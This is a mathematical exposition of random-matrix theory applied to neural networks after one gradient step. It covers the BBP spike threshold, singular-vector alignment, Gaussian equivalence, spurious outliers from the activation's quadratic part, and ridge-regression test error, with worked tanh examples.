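For 4000 samples in 1000 dimensions, $c=0.25$ and the critical value is 1.5. The largest sample eigenvalue is 2.25 when the true eigenvalue is 1.4, the same as for pure noise, and rises to 2.5 when the true eigenvalue is 2. The sample eigenvalue is larger than the true one because noise in the other 999 directions contributes to it.

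With $M$ samples, the random fluctuations are of order $M^{-2/3}$ below the threshold and $M^{-1/2}$ above it. Baik and colleagues proved all this for complex samples and conjectured that real samples have the same critical value. They derived this value through a long calculation and had no intuitive explanation for it.

### A random matrix plus a rank-one term

A sample with extra variance in the direction $u$ can be written as $z+\theta g u$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $g$ is an independent standard Gaussian number. The data matrix is then noise plus a rank-one term. The variance along $u$ is $\ell=1+\theta^2$, so the condition $\ell>1+\sqrt c$ becomes $\theta>c^{1/4}$.

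*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) directly analyzes the sum of a rectangular noise matrix and a low-rank term. Its theorem covers real and complex matrices and many kinds of noise besides Gaussian. It requires the signal vectors to be independent of the noise and to have no preferred orientation relative to it. The weights meet this requirement because $\hat\beta$ and $a$ are independent of $W_0$.

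The derivation needs only the resolvent. Suppose $s$ is a singular value of $W=W_0+\theta ua^\top$ with unit singular vectors $x$ and $y$, so that $Wy=sx$ and $W^\top x=sy$. Write $p=\langle u,x\rangle$ and $q=\langle a,y\rangle$. Then

$$sx-W_0y=\theta q\,u,\qquad sy-W_0^\top x=\theta p\,a .$$

If $s$ is not already a singular value of $W_0$, we can eliminate $y$:

$$x=(s^2I-W_0W_0^\top)^{-1}\bigl(\theta q s\,u+\theta p\,W_0a\bigr).$$

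Now take the inner product with $u$. The term containing both $u$ and $W_0a$ tends to zero, because the two vectors are independent and point in unrelated directions. The term containing $u$ twice tends to a normalised trace, by the deterministic equivalent. The same steps for $y$ give a matching equation, so in the limit

$$p=\theta q\,\varphi_d(s),\qquad q=\theta p\,\varphi_N(s),$$

$$\varphi_d(s)=\frac sd\operatorname{tr}(s^2I-W_0W_0^\top)^{-1},\qquad \varphi_N(s)=\frac sN\operatorname{tr}(s^2I-W_0^\top W_0)^{-1}.$$

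Neither $p$ nor $q$ can be zero, since $s$ would then be a singular value of $W_0$ alone. Multiplying the two equations gives the outlier equation

$$D(s)=\varphi_d(s)\,\varphi_N(s)=\frac1{\theta^2}.$$

### Where the threshold comes from

To the right of the bulk, $D(s)$ decreases steadily towards zero. A strong signal makes $1/\theta^2$ small, so the solution of $D(s)=1/\theta^2$ lies far from the bulk. As the signal weakens, the solution moves towards the edge of the bulk. But $D$ is finite at the edge, and once $1/\theta^2$ exceeds $D(\text{edge})$, no solution exists. The threshold is therefore $\theta=D(\text{edge})^{-1/2}$.

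For Gaussian weights we can solve the equation explicitly. In terms of the Stieltjes transform $m$ of $W_0^\top W_0$, with $z=s^2$, the Marchenko–Pastur quadratic reduces $D$ to $-1-z\,m(z)$. Substituting this back into the quadratic gives

$$z=\frac{(1+D)(1+\psi_2D)}{D},$$

and setting $D=1/\theta^2$ gives the location of the spike:

$$s^2=\frac{(1+\theta^2)(\psi_2+\theta^2)}{\theta^2}=\theta^2+\frac{\psi_2}{\theta^2}+1+\psi_2 .$$

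The right-hand side is smallest at $\theta^2=\sqrt{\psi_2}$, where it equals $(1+\sqrt{\psi_2})^2$, the edge of the bulk. **A spike therefore exists if and only if $\theta>\psi_2^{1/4}$, and it emerges continuously from the edge.**

The condition on $\theta$ has to be checked before the formula is used, because the formula still gives a value above the edge when $\theta$ is below the threshold. For example, at $\psi_2=1$ and $\theta=0.5$ it gives $s=2.5$. This value comes from the wrong root of the quadratic and is not a singular value.

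If the low-rank term has several orthogonal parts, each has its own $\theta_i$, which must exceed the threshold separately for that part to stand out from the bulk. *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) applies the same result to input data drawn from a mixture of three Gaussian classes. With 5000 samples in 15,000 dimensions, the ratio in place of $\psi_2$ is $1/3$ and the threshold is 0.76. The signals have strengths 2.0, 1.18 and 1.0, all above the threshold, and the formula places them at 2.33, 1.72 and 1.63, outside the bulk edge of 1.58.

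### The two losses in alignment

The spike's singular vector is a noisy copy of $\hat\beta$, which is a noisy copy of the hidden direction $\beta_*$, so alignment with $\beta_*$ drops at each step.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi obtain the loss to the bulk from the slope of $D$ at the spike:

$$p^2\to\frac{-2\varphi_d(s)}{\theta^2D'(s)}=1-\frac{\psi_2+\theta^2}{\theta^2(\theta^2+1)} .$$

The slope of $D$ is infinite at the edge of the bulk, so the alignment rises from zero at the threshold. For the right singular vector, which lies in the space of neurons and aligns with $a$, the limit is $1-\psi_2(1+\theta^2)/(\theta^2(\theta^2+\psi_2))$. It is easy to confuse the left and right limits if a paper stores $W$ transposed. They are equal at $\psi_2=1$, so a test on a square matrix will not reveal the mistake. At $\psi_2=2$ and $\theta=1.5$, the limit is 0.42 for the left vector and 0.32 for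 the right.

The loss to noise in $\hat\beta$ simply multiplies the loss to the bulk. To see why, split the top singular vector $u_1$ into a part along $\hat\beta$ and a part perpendicular to it. The distribution of $W_0$ does not change under rotations of the input space, including those that leave $\hat\beta$ fixed. The perpendicular part therefore points in a uniformly random direction, and in high dimensions it has no alignment with $\beta_*$. Only the part along $\hat\beta$ counts:

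$$\langle u_1,\beta_*\rangle^2\;\to\;\underbrace{\frac{(c_1^*)^2}{\lVert\hat\beta\rVert^2}}_{\text{noise in }\hat\beta}\times\underbrace{\Bigl(1-\frac{\psi_2+\theta^2}{\theta^2(\theta^2+1)}\Bigr)}_{\text{bulk}} .$$

This is Theorem 3 of Ba and colleagues, who reach it by carrying $\beta_*$ through the resolvent calculation. For noiseless labels their threshold parameter is

$$\theta=c_1\eta\sqrt{(c_1^*)^2+\frac{\mathbb E[f^{*2}]}{\psi_1}} .$$

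Besides the set-up and the conditions on $c_0$ and $c_1$ given earlier, the analysis assumes a Lipschitz target, an activation whose first three derivatives are bounded, and a constant $\eta$. Below the threshold, the top singular value tends to $1+\sqrt{\psi_2}$ and the alignment tends to zero. The remaining singular values keep their initial limits both above and below the threshold.

### A worked example

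For a tanh network and a noiseless tanh target with $\psi_1=4$ and $\psi_2=1$ (for instance, $d=N=1000$ and $n=4000$), the norm $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert$ is $0.682$, so $\theta=0.606\times0.682\,\eta=0.413\,\eta$. The threshold for separation, $\theta=1$, corresponds to $\eta\approx2.42$.

At $\psi_2=1$, the formulas simplify to $\theta+1/\theta$ for the location of the spike and $1-1/\theta^2$ for the bulk factor. The factor for the noise in $\hat\beta$ is 0.79 at every step size because it depends on the data.

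| $\eta$ | $\theta$ | Top singular value (bulk edge 2) | Alignment with $\hat\beta$ | Alignment with $\beta_*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 3.31 | 3.61 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

A larger step brings the alignment closer to 0.79 but never above it. Going further takes more samples.

Width has only a weak effect on the threshold, which grows as the fourth root of $\psi_2$. A network with 16 times as many neurons needs twice the step size, $\eta\approx4.84$.

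Just above the threshold, the spike is hard to see. At $\eta=2.6$ the formula gives a spike at 2.005, only 0.005 above the edge of the bulk. With $d=N=1000$, the top singular value of pure noise fluctuates by about 0.01, so a histogram cannot show this gap. But the top singular vector's alignment with $\beta_*$ is about 0.11, a hundred times the value for a random direction. The gap grows with the square of the distance from the threshold and the alignment grows linearly, so the singular vector is the more sensitive test when the true direction is known.

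The theorem is also weakest there. Ba and colleagues pass from the rank-one approximation to the actual weights using the Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds the rotation of a singular vector by the size of the neglected remainder divided by the gap to the bulk. The remainder vanishes in the limit, but at these dimensions it is of order 0.01 and exceeds the gap, so the bound is uninformative.

### Spikes without learning

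Noise lengthens $\hat\beta$ and so raises $\theta$, which can create a spike or move an existing one further from the bulk. The table fixes $\eta=4$ and $\psi_2=1$ and varies only the data.

| Labels | $n/d$ | $\theta$ | Top singular value | Alignment with $\beta_*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh z$ | 4 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 0.50 |
| $\tanh z$ | 1/4 | 3.38 | 3.67 | 0.17 |
| $\tanh z$ plus noise of variance 1 | 4 | 2.05 | 2.54 | 0.39 |
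| $H_3(z)$ | 4 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 0 |
| $\lvert z\rvert$ | 4 | 1.21 | 2.04 | 0 |
| $\lvert z\rvert$ minus its mean | 4 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 0 |
| noise of variance 1, no target | 4 | 1.21 | 2.04 | – |

Cutting the sample size by a factor of 16 raises the spike from 2.26 to 3.67 but lowers the alignment from 0.50 to 0.17, so the network with the higher spike has learned less.

The targets $H_3(z)$ and $\lvert z\rvert$ have $c_1^*=0$, so their spikes consist entirely of noise. (The theorem does not cover $H_3$, which is not Lipschitz, but calculating $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert$ requires only moments.) The spike for $\lvert z\rvert$ is in exactly the same place as the spike for labels unrelated to the inputs, because both sets of labels have mean square 1. Subtracting the mean from the $\lvert z\rvert$ labels removes their spike completely.

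Label noise can increase the top singular vector's alignment with $\beta_*$. At $\eta=2.2$ the noiseless tanh example is below the threshold and the alignment is zero. Adding label noise of variance 1 raises $\theta$ from 0.91 to 1.13, which produces a spike whose alignment with $\beta_*$ is 0.11. The noise does this only by making the update longer, and adds no information about $\beta_*$. A larger step would also lengthen the update, without making $\hat\beta$ worse.

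A simple control is to shuffle the labels and take the step again. Shuffling destroys the link between inputs and labels but preserves the labels' mean square, so it leaves only the noise part of $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert^2$. For the tanh target at $n/d=4$, the spike disappears because $\theta$ falls to 0.76. At $n/d=1/4$, a spike remains at 3.37, so noise accounts for most of the original spike at 3.67. For $H_3$, the spike does not move.

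We can also skip the spectrum and estimate the linear signal directly, since

$$\lVert\hat\beta\rVert^2-\frac dn\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ny_i^2\;\to\;(c_1^*)^2 .$$

If this difference is indistinguishable from zero, the data give no evidence that a spike in $W_1$ carries a linear signal, however far the spike lies from the bulk.

### Learning without a spike

The absence of a spike does not mean that the step learned nothing. At $\eta=2$ the table for the worked example gives an alignment of zero, but the update is still present in the weights. Anyone who knows the second layer can recover it by computing

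$$W_1a\approx W_0a+\theta u .$$

The vector $W_0a$ is random and has length close to 1, so the alignment of $W_1a$ with $\hat\beta$ is $\theta^2/(1+\theta^2)\approx0.41$, and its alignment with $\beta_*$ is about 0.32. This formula has no threshold. The BBP transition limits what a singular value decomposition of $W_1$ can find without using $a$, not what the weights contain. Ba and colleagues prove that, for odd activations, the test error is lower than that of random features at every positive constant step size, provided $c_1$ and $c_1^*$ are both non-zero.

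### Two discrepancies in the original theorem

In the May 2022 version of the paper by Ba and colleagues, the definition of $\theta$ contains the mean square of the target but not the variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ of the label noise, although the theorem allows noisy labels. The noise belongs there. Their own proof expands $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert^2$ and picks up a term $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\psi_1$, which then drops out when they substitute the definition of $\theta$. The alignment formula of Moniri and colleagues also includes the noise variance. The correct parameter is

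$$\theta=c_1\eta\sqrt{(c_1^*)^2+\frac{\mathbb E[f^{*2}]+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\psi_1}} .$$

The difference matters when the labels are noisy. For the tanh example with noise of variance 1, the threshold is $\eta\approx1.95$, whereas the uncorrected formula gives 2.42.

The other discrepancy concerns the simulation that illustrates the theorem. Its caption lists a tanh network, a ReLU target, noise of standard deviation 0.2, $\eta=2$, $\psi_1=4$ and $\psi_2=2$. For ReLU, $c_1^*=0.5$ and the mean square is also 0.5, so

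$$\theta=0.606\times2\times\sqrt{0.25+0.54/4}\approx0.75 .$$

The threshold is $2^{1/4}\approx1.19$, but $\theta$ is only 0.74 at these settings, so by the theorem there should be no spike. A spike would need $\eta>3.16$. Yet the paper presents the figure as an example of a spike whose singular vector aligns with the target. The missing noise term doesn't explain this, because including it raises $\theta$ only to 0.75.

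A factor of two in the gradient would explain it. The abstract defines the loss as the mean squared error, while the formal set-up includes a factor of ½. If the simulation omitted the ½, the effective step doubles and $\theta\approx1.50$. The formula then predicts a spike at 2.48, just outside the bulk edge of 2.41, with an alignment of 0.27. This is a guess, but rerunning the simulation with the ½ would test it. The top singular value should then stay at the edge, and the alignment should be close to zero. The location formula alone cannot show whether the direction separates from the bulk, because at $\theta=0.75$ it returns the meaningless value 2.67.

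### Other starting weights move the threshold

The threshold $\psi_2^{1/4}$ is specific to a first layer with independent entries. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that the threshold depends on how the density of singular values behaves at the edge of the bulk. The threshold is positive if the density falls to zero there, as it does for Gaussian weights. Otherwise, $D$ is infinite at the edge and every signal produces a spike, however weak.

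A random orthogonal matrix is the extreme case, since all its singular values equal 1. A rank-one term of norm $\theta$ then produces a spike at $(\theta+\sqrt{\theta^2+4})/2$. If the worked example starts from such a matrix, the step $\eta=2$ gives a spike at 1.50 and an alignment with $\beta_*$ of about 0.54. The same step gives no spike if the initial weights are Gaussian.

Pairing neurons to cancel the initial output has the opposite effect. Let $V$ hold one neuron from each pair. The cross terms between noise and signal cancel, leaving

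$$W_1W_1^\top\approx2VV^\top+\theta^2uu^\top .$$

The outlier equation for this sum has a solution only if $\theta^2>2+\sqrt{2\psi_2}$. At $\psi_2=1$, pairing the neurons raises the threshold on $\theta$ from 1 to 1.85. The worked example then needs $\eta>4.47$ to produce a spike, so it has none at $\eta=4$, where the usual threshold predicts one.

The bulk can also change during training. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, study a linear network that learns a rank-one matrix from unlimited data. Each step of size $\epsilon$ multiplies the initial weights by $1-\epsilon$ and adds $\epsilon$ times the target, so the noise shrinks while the signal grows. For a square weight matrix whose initial entries have variance one over the input dimension, a single step produces a spike only if $\epsilon>1/2$. With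 $\epsilon=0.1$ there is no spike at first, but after seven steps the noise has shrunk to 48 percent of its initial size, the signal has reached 52 percent of the target, and a spike separates. Park and colleagues also find that when steps are too large, isolated eigenvalues appear that do not align with the signal. In Ba and colleagues' network, the first step leaves the bulk unchanged because the initial output is almost zero and contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

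## How to carry the spike through the activation when the step is constant

The second stage of training uses the hidden-layer outputs, not the weights themselves, so the learned direction must first pass through the activation. Let $\tilde X$ be the $n\times d$ matrix of fresh inputs and $\sigma(\tilde XW)$ the $n\times N$ feature matrix, with one row per sample and one column per neuron. The sample covariance $\frac1n\sigma(\tilde XW)^\top\sigma(\tilde XW)$ compares neurons, and the conjugate kernel $\frac1N\sigma(\tilde XW)\sigma(\tilde XW)^\top$ compares samples. The kernel's non-zero eigenvalues are $n/N$ times those of the covariance. All eigenvalues below refer to the covariance.

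The running example is again a tanh network with a noiseless tanh target, $d=N=1000$, and $n=4000$ samples in each of the two batches.

### Gaussian equivalence

Before training, each feature splits into a linear part and a remainder, $\sigma(\langle x,w_i\rangle)=c_1\langle x,w_i\rangle+\sigma_\perp(\langle x,w_i\rangle)$. Gaussian equivalence replaces the remainder with independent noise of the same size:

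$$\sigma(\langle x,w_i\rangle)\;\longrightarrow\;c_1\langle x,w_i\rangle+c_{>1}z_i,\qquad c_{>1}^2=\sum_{k\ge2}k!\,c_k^2,$$

where the $z_i$ are standard Gaussian variables, drawn afresh for every sample and neuron. For tanh, $c_1^2=0.367$ and $c_{>1}^2=0.027$.

The remainder is a fixed function of $x$, so there is nothing random about it once $x$ is known. The replacement works because the remainders of different neurons are almost uncorrelated. For two weight vectors of length 1,

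$$\mathbb E\bigl[\sigma(\langle x,w_i\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle x,w_j\rangle)\bigr]=\sum_k k!\,c_k^2\,\langle w_i,w_j\rangle^k .$$

Random weight vectors have inner products of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 in the example. The linear term keeps this correlation, but the cubic term cubes it to about 0.00003, with random signs. For tanh, the off-diagonal entries from the cubic and higher terms form a matrix with operator norm below 0.001, so the remainder's covariance is practically $c_{>1}^2I$. The quadratic term squares the correlations, so its off-diagonal entries are all positive and cannot cancel. This term is zero for tanh, and a separate calculation below covers its effect for other activations.

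Hu and Lu (2020) proved in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* that the original features and their Gaussian replacements give the same training and test errors in the limit. Their proof adapts the Lindeberg method, a classical way to prove the central limit theorem. Earlier papers had assumed the equivalence without proof.

The equivalence also gives the bulk. For fixed weights, the population covariance of the features, meaning the covariance over infinitely many inputs, is close to

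$$\Sigma=c_1^2W^\top W+c_{>1}^2I .$$

Its eigenvalues follow a distribution $\nu$, which is the Marchenko–Pastur law of $W_0^\top W_0$ scaled by $c_1^2$ and shifted by $c_{>1}^2$. In the example, $\nu$ runs from 0.03 to 1.50. A finite sample spreads the eigenvalues again, as it does for any covariance matrix, and with 4000 samples the upper edge moves to 1.82. If $c_1=0$, all population eigenvalues are equal and the bulk is an ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law.

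### Why random features learn only the linear part

Under Gaussian equivalence, the network's prediction is a linear function of $x$ plus noise. Neither the linear function nor the noise correlates with the nonlinear part of the target, so the error includes all of that part, regardless of the number of neurons or the choice of penalty.

Ba and colleagues combine this with earlier results to get a lower bound on the test error of ridge regression. In the proportional limit, the error is at least $\mathbb E[(f^*_{>1})^2]$, where $f^*_{>1}$ is the target minus its constant and linear parts. The bound covers random features, the neural tangent kernel, and smooth kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs or the distance between them.

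A Taylor expansion explains this for an inner-product kernel $k(x,x')=g(\langle x,x'\rangle/d)$. For two different samples, $\langle x,x'\rangle/d$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$. The linear term of $g$ gives a multiple of $XX^\top/d$. The quadratic term is of order $1/d$, and apart from its average and a small contribution from the lengths of the inputs, it forms a matrix whose operator norm is of order $\sqrt n/d$, which vanishes as $d$ grows with $n$ proportional to $d$. On the diagonal, where each sample is paired with itself, the higher terms do not vanish, but they only add a multiple of the identity, which acts as an extra ridge penalty.

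For the neural tangent kernel, the extra penalty has an explicit form. Its error equals that of ridge regression on the raw inputs with penalty

$$\frac{\lambda+\operatorname{Var}(\sigma'(z))}{c_1^2\,\psi_1}.$$

In the tanh example this is about 0.065 even at $\lambda=0$. The best penalty for the raw inputs would be 0.019, which gives an error of 0.036. The lower bound of 0.027 is the error of the best linear function when that function is known exactly, so a method that has to estimate it from 4000 samples has a somewhat larger error.

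The argument needs $n$ to be much smaller than $d^2$. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies random features at the quadratic scaling, where Gaussian equivalence fails and must be replaced by a conditional version. The quadratic part of the target becomes learnable at this scaling, but in 1000 dimensions learning it takes on the order of a million samples.

### Spikes that exist before training

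Activations with a quadratic part can produce outliers in an untrained network. The quadratic part of a feature is $c_2(\langle x_i,w_j\rangle^2-1)$, and its size depends partly on the lengths of the two vectors:

$$c_2\bigl(\langle x_i,w_j\rangle^2-1\bigr)\approx c_2\Bigl(\frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{d}-1\Bigr)+c_2\bigl(\lVert w_j\rVert^2-1\bigr)+\dots$$

A long input raises the quadratic part of all its features at once, and a long weight vector raises that of its neuron on all samples. Each effect is a rank-one term in the feature matrix. For Gaussian vectors both length terms have variance $2/d$, so each rank-one term contributes the same strength to the covariance,

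$$\alpha=2c_2^2\,\frac Nd .$$

These spikes have nothing to do with the labels, and the literature calls them uninformative.

Benigni and Péché (2022), in *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks*, proved that no outlier appears if $\mathbb E[\sigma''(z)]=2c_2$ is zero, as it is for every odd activation. Otherwise the largest eigenvalue has the same limit as that of a linear matrix with an added rank-two term. When $c_1=0$ and the activation has mean square 1, they obtain an explicit threshold. An outlier exists if $\alpha>\sqrt{N/n}$, and it lies at

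$$\frac{(1+\alpha)(N/n+\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

For the activation $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and the dimensions of the running example, $\alpha=1$ and the threshold is 0.5. The untrained network has an outlier at 2.5, above the bulk edge of 2.25.

The outlier, unlike the bulk, depends on how the entries are distributed. In general, the factor 2 in $\alpha$ becomes the kurtosis minus 1, which measures how much the squared entries vary. Benigni and Péché ran simulations with inputs whose entries were all $\pm1$. When the weights were also $\pm1$, all vectors had the same length and no outlier appeared. With a mixture of $\pm1$ and Gaussian weights, an outlier separated from the bulk, and with fully Gaussian weights it moved further out.

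Their theorem gives only the largest eigenvalue and no eigenvectors. Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, describe all the uninformative outliers and their eigenspace for Gaussian data and weights, including activations with $c_1\ne0$. There are either no such outliers or two, which converge to the same location. The eigenspace of the two aligns partly with the constant vector over the samples and partly with a vector whose entries are, to leading order, the squared lengths of the inputs.

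Cranston and colleagues also show that **no uninformative spike appears, at any ratio of samples to dimensions, if the quadratic part of the activation has a smaller mean square than the linear part, $2c_2^2<c_1^2$.** Centred GELU satisfies this condition. Centred ReLU does too, with a mean square of 0.08 for the quadratic part and 0.25 for the linear part, although it is not smooth enough for the theorem. To produce the spikes, Cranston and colleagues used shifted and scaled cosines $\cos(az)$, which have no linear part. With $n=6000$ and $N=d=1000$, the untrained features had no outlier at $a=2$ and two at $a=1.5$, close to the predicted location. These results agree with the explicit threshold, since $\alpha/\sqrt{N/n}$ is 0.74 at $a=2$ and 1.63 at $a=1.5$.

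An uncentred activation produces a much larger spurious eigenvalue, of about $c_0^2N$. For uncentred ReLU with 1000 neurons, this eigenvalue is about 159 and can hide the rest of the spectrum on a plot.

Several checks separate these outliers from learned ones:

- Compute the spectrum before the gradient step. An uninformative spike is already there.
- Compare the eigenvector over the samples with the constant vector and with the squared input lengths. A learned spike instead follows the projections $\tilde X\hat\beta$.
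- Rescale all inputs to length $\sqrt d$ and all initial weight vectors to length 1. This removes both rank-one terms and leaves the learned direction in place. Moniri and colleagues, who start their neurons on the unit sphere, already avoid one of the two.

### The population covariance after the step

A constant step moves the neurons so little that they remain nearly orthogonal and the higher powers of their inner products remain negligible. For odd activations, Ba and colleagues show that the population covariance after one step still approaches $c_1^2W_1^\top W_1+c_{>1}^2I$ in operator norm.

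The activation thus treats the spike like any other part of the spectrum. A singular value $s_1$ of the weights becomes a population eigenvalue

$$\ell=c_1^2s_1^2+c_{>1}^2 .$$

At $\eta=4$ the weights have a spike at 2.26, so the population covariance has a spike at $\ell=0.367\times5.10+0.027\approx1.90$, above its bulk edge of 1.50. Since $\ell$ increases with $s_1$, the population covariance has a spike exactly when the weights do, which is when $\theta>\psi_2^{1/4}$, or $\eta>2.42$ in the example. The eigenvectors stay the same because adding a multiple of the identity does not change them.

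If $c_1=0$ this channel is closed. All population eigenvalues equal $c_{>1}^2$ and a bounded spike in the weights leaves no trace in the features.

### The second threshold

Because the second batch is finite, its sampling noise can hide a spike in the population covariance. This resembles the original problem of Baik and colleagues, except that the bulk of true eigenvalues is spread over an interval instead of sitting at 1. Statisticians had already solved this problem for features that are linear in independent variables. Nonlinear features need a new proof, because all neurons share the same input and the spike cannot be separated from the bulk as an independent block. Wang and colleagues get around this by adding a large low-rank term to the resolvent along the spike's direction, reducing the outliers to the roots of a small determinant, and proving that the deterministic equivalent holds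 up to any point outside the bulk.

With $\gamma=N/n$, their result uses the function

$$z(s)=-\frac1s+\gamma\int\frac{t}{1+ts}\,d\nu(t).$$

A population spike $\ell$ corresponds to $s=-1/\ell$. It produces an outlier in the sample covariance if and only if $z'(-1/\ell)>0$. The outlier then lies at

$$z(-1/\ell)=\ell\Bigl(1+\gamma\int\frac{t}{\ell-t}\,d\nu(t)\Bigr),$$

and the squared cosine between the sample eigenvector and the population eigenvector tends to

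$$\varphi(s)=-\frac{s\,z'(s)}{z(s)}\quad\text{at } s=-1/\ell .$$

The sign condition has a direct reading. For large $\ell$, a larger population eigenvalue gives a larger sample eigenvalue. Close to the population bulk the formula runs the other way, because the integral grows faster than $\ell$ shrinks. The turning point is the edge of the sample bulk, and population spikes on the wrong side of it disappear. Written out,

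$$\frac{z'(-1/\ell)}{\ell^2}=1-\gamma\int\frac{t^2}{(\ell-t)^2}\,d\nu(t),$$

so the condition is easiest to satisfy when $\gamma$ is small, that is, when the second batch has many samples per neuron.

In the running example $\gamma=0.25$. The condition requires $\ell>1.533$, slightly above the population edge of 1.495, which translates to $\theta>1.17$ and $\eta>2.84$. **Between $\eta=2.42$ and $\eta=2.84$ the weights have a spike but the sampled features do not.**

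| $\eta$ | Top population eigenvalue (edge 1.495) | Top sample eigenvalue (edge 1.82) | $\varphi$ | Alignment with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.495 | 1.82 | – | 0 |
| 2.6 | 1.502 | 1.82 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 2.08 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 4.80 | 4.92 | 0.97 | 0.66 |

As with the weights, the location formula gives a value even when there is no outlier. At $\eta=2.6$ it returns 1.84, just above the edge of the bulk.

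The theorem assumes batches of equal size, but the two batches play different roles in the calculation. The first determines $\theta$, and the second determines only $\gamma$. If the second batch had 1000 samples instead of 4000, $\gamma$ would be 1 and the second threshold would rise from 2.84 to about 3.45. A missing spike in the features can therefore mean that the second batch is too small. Recomputing the spectrum with the same weights on a larger batch shows whether this is the cause.

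### Alignment with the test labels

An outlier in the kernel has an eigenvector $\hat u$ with one entry per sample, which can be compared directly with the vector $\tilde y$ of fresh labels. Wang and colleagues calculate their overlap. Their formula rearranges into four factors:

$$\frac{(\tilde y^\top\hat u)^2}{\lVert\tilde y\rVert^2}\;\to\;\frac{(c_1^*)^2}{\mathbb E[y^2]}\;\times\;\langle u_1,\beta_*\rangle^2\;\times\;\frac{c_1^2s_1^2}{\ell}\;\times\;\frac{z'(-1/\ell)}{\ell^2}.$$

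The first factor is the linear share of the labels' mean square, and the second is the alignment of the weight spike with the hidden direction. The third is the share of the spike's feature variance that comes from the linear part of the activation. The fourth comes from sampling noise and falls to zero at the second threshold. At $\eta=4$ the product is $0.93\times0.50\times0.99\times0.89\approx0.41$.

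The activation itself costs almost nothing here. Most of the loss was already present in the weights. With a noisier target the first factor would drop too, since $\mathbb E[y^2]$ includes the label noise. (Wang and colleagues also include the noise variance in $\theta$, in agreement with the corrected form of the threshold parameter.)

The theorem allows any fixed number of constant steps on the first batch, and its result depends on the step sizes only through their sum. The network's output is still of order $1/\sqrt N$ after these steps, so each new gradient is nearly equal to the first.

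Ba and colleagues conjectured much of this in 2022. They predicted that, for odd activations and constant steps, the trained features and their Gaussian replacements have the same singular values in the limit, and that their top singular vectors have the same overlap with the labels. Wang and colleagues confirm the prediction for the spike and its overlap when the target is a single-index model. They replace oddness with the weaker condition $\mathbb E[\sigma'']=0$, but require the target's link function to meet it too. The theorem therefore doesn't cover targets with a quadratic part, such as ReLU, or targets with several hidden directions.

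The evidence suggests that the first restriction is needed only for the proof. Wang and colleagues trained a tanh network with $d=2048$ and $N=1024$ on a SoftPlus target, $\log(1+e^z)$, which has a quadratic part. Over ten runs, with various sample sizes and numbers of steps, the measured alignment followed the predicted curves.

Ba and colleagues illustrate the conjecture with a figure that shows a spike for a SoftPlus network and a tanh target at $\eta=2$, $\psi_1=1.5$ and $\psi_2=1.25$. With noiseless labels, these settings should not produce a spike, because they give $\theta\approx0.79$, below the threshold of 1.06, and the quadratic part of SoftPlus is too small to create an uninformative one. Doubling the step gives $\theta\approx1.59$ and a visible outlier, so the missing factor of two that would explain their plot of the weights would also explain this figure.

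### Test error after one constant step

A spike is a property of the spectrum, but the goal is for the second layer to predict better. Ba and colleagues first extend Gaussian equivalence to the trained network. If the activation is odd, the target is single-index, and the second stage uses fresh data, then after any fixed number of constant steps, ridge regression has the same test error on the trained features as on their Gaussian replacement.

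They then compare the errors $\mathcal R_0$ and $\mathcal R_1$ before and after one step, at the same penalty $\lambda$. Their Theorem 7 states that

$$\mathcal R_0(\lambda)-\mathcal R_1(\lambda)\;\to\;\delta\ge0,$$

and that $\delta$ is zero only if $c_1$, $c_1^*$ or $\eta$ is zero. The improvement does not require more samples than dimensions, or an activation that matches the link function.

Knowing the eigenvalues is not enough to compute $\delta$, because the error depends on how the weights are oriented relative to $\beta_*$. The label noise, on the other hand, contributes the same amount before and after the step. Its contribution is an average over all directions in feature space, and a rank-one change cannot move such an average. What changes is the part of the error that comes from not representing the linear signal. It depends on the first layer through one expression and its derivative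 in $p$. For $N=d$ the expression is

$$\beta_*^\top(W_1W_1^\top+pI)^{-1}\beta_*\;\to\;(1-\rho^2)\,g+\rho^2\,\frac{g}{1+\theta^2pg^2}.$$

Here $\rho^2$ is the alignment of $\hat\beta$ with $\beta_*$ (0.79 in the example), and $g$ is the value of the left-hand side before training. The positive number $p$ combines the ridge penalty with the noise from the activation, and grows with both.

This formula explains why the test error has no threshold. A spike in the weights is a pole of the resolvent, which occurs at a negative $p$ where the denominator $1+\theta^2pg^2$ vanishes. Ridge regression evaluates the resolvent at a positive $p$, where the denominator is at least 1 and grows smoothly with $\theta$, so even a step too small to create a spike improves the prediction.

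With $\lambda=0.01$, which is close to the best penalty for the untrained network, the standard formulas for ridge regression give these errors in the running example:

| First layer | Spike in weights | Spike in features | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| random start | no | no | 0.148 |
| $\eta=2$ | no | no | 0.117 |
| $\eta=4$ | yes | yes | 0.087 |
| $\eta=8$ | yes | yes | 0.068 |
| lower bound | – | – | 0.027 |

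At $\eta=2$ the error falls by a fifth without any visible change in either spectrum. Larger constant values of $\eta$ reduce it to about 0.059 but no further, because the noise in $\hat\beta$ remains. The trained features are still equivalent to a noisy linear map, so the lower bound from the untrained network still applies. The step makes the linear part of the target easier to fit, but the network still cannot fit the nonlinear part.

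Ridge regression on the raw inputs of the second batch alone has an error of 0.036 at its best penalty, lower than the error of every network in the table. With $N=d$, some singular values of $W_0$ are close to zero, so the first layer nearly erases part of the input before it reaches the second layer. Theorem 7 shows that the step improves on random features, which are a weak baseline in this example.

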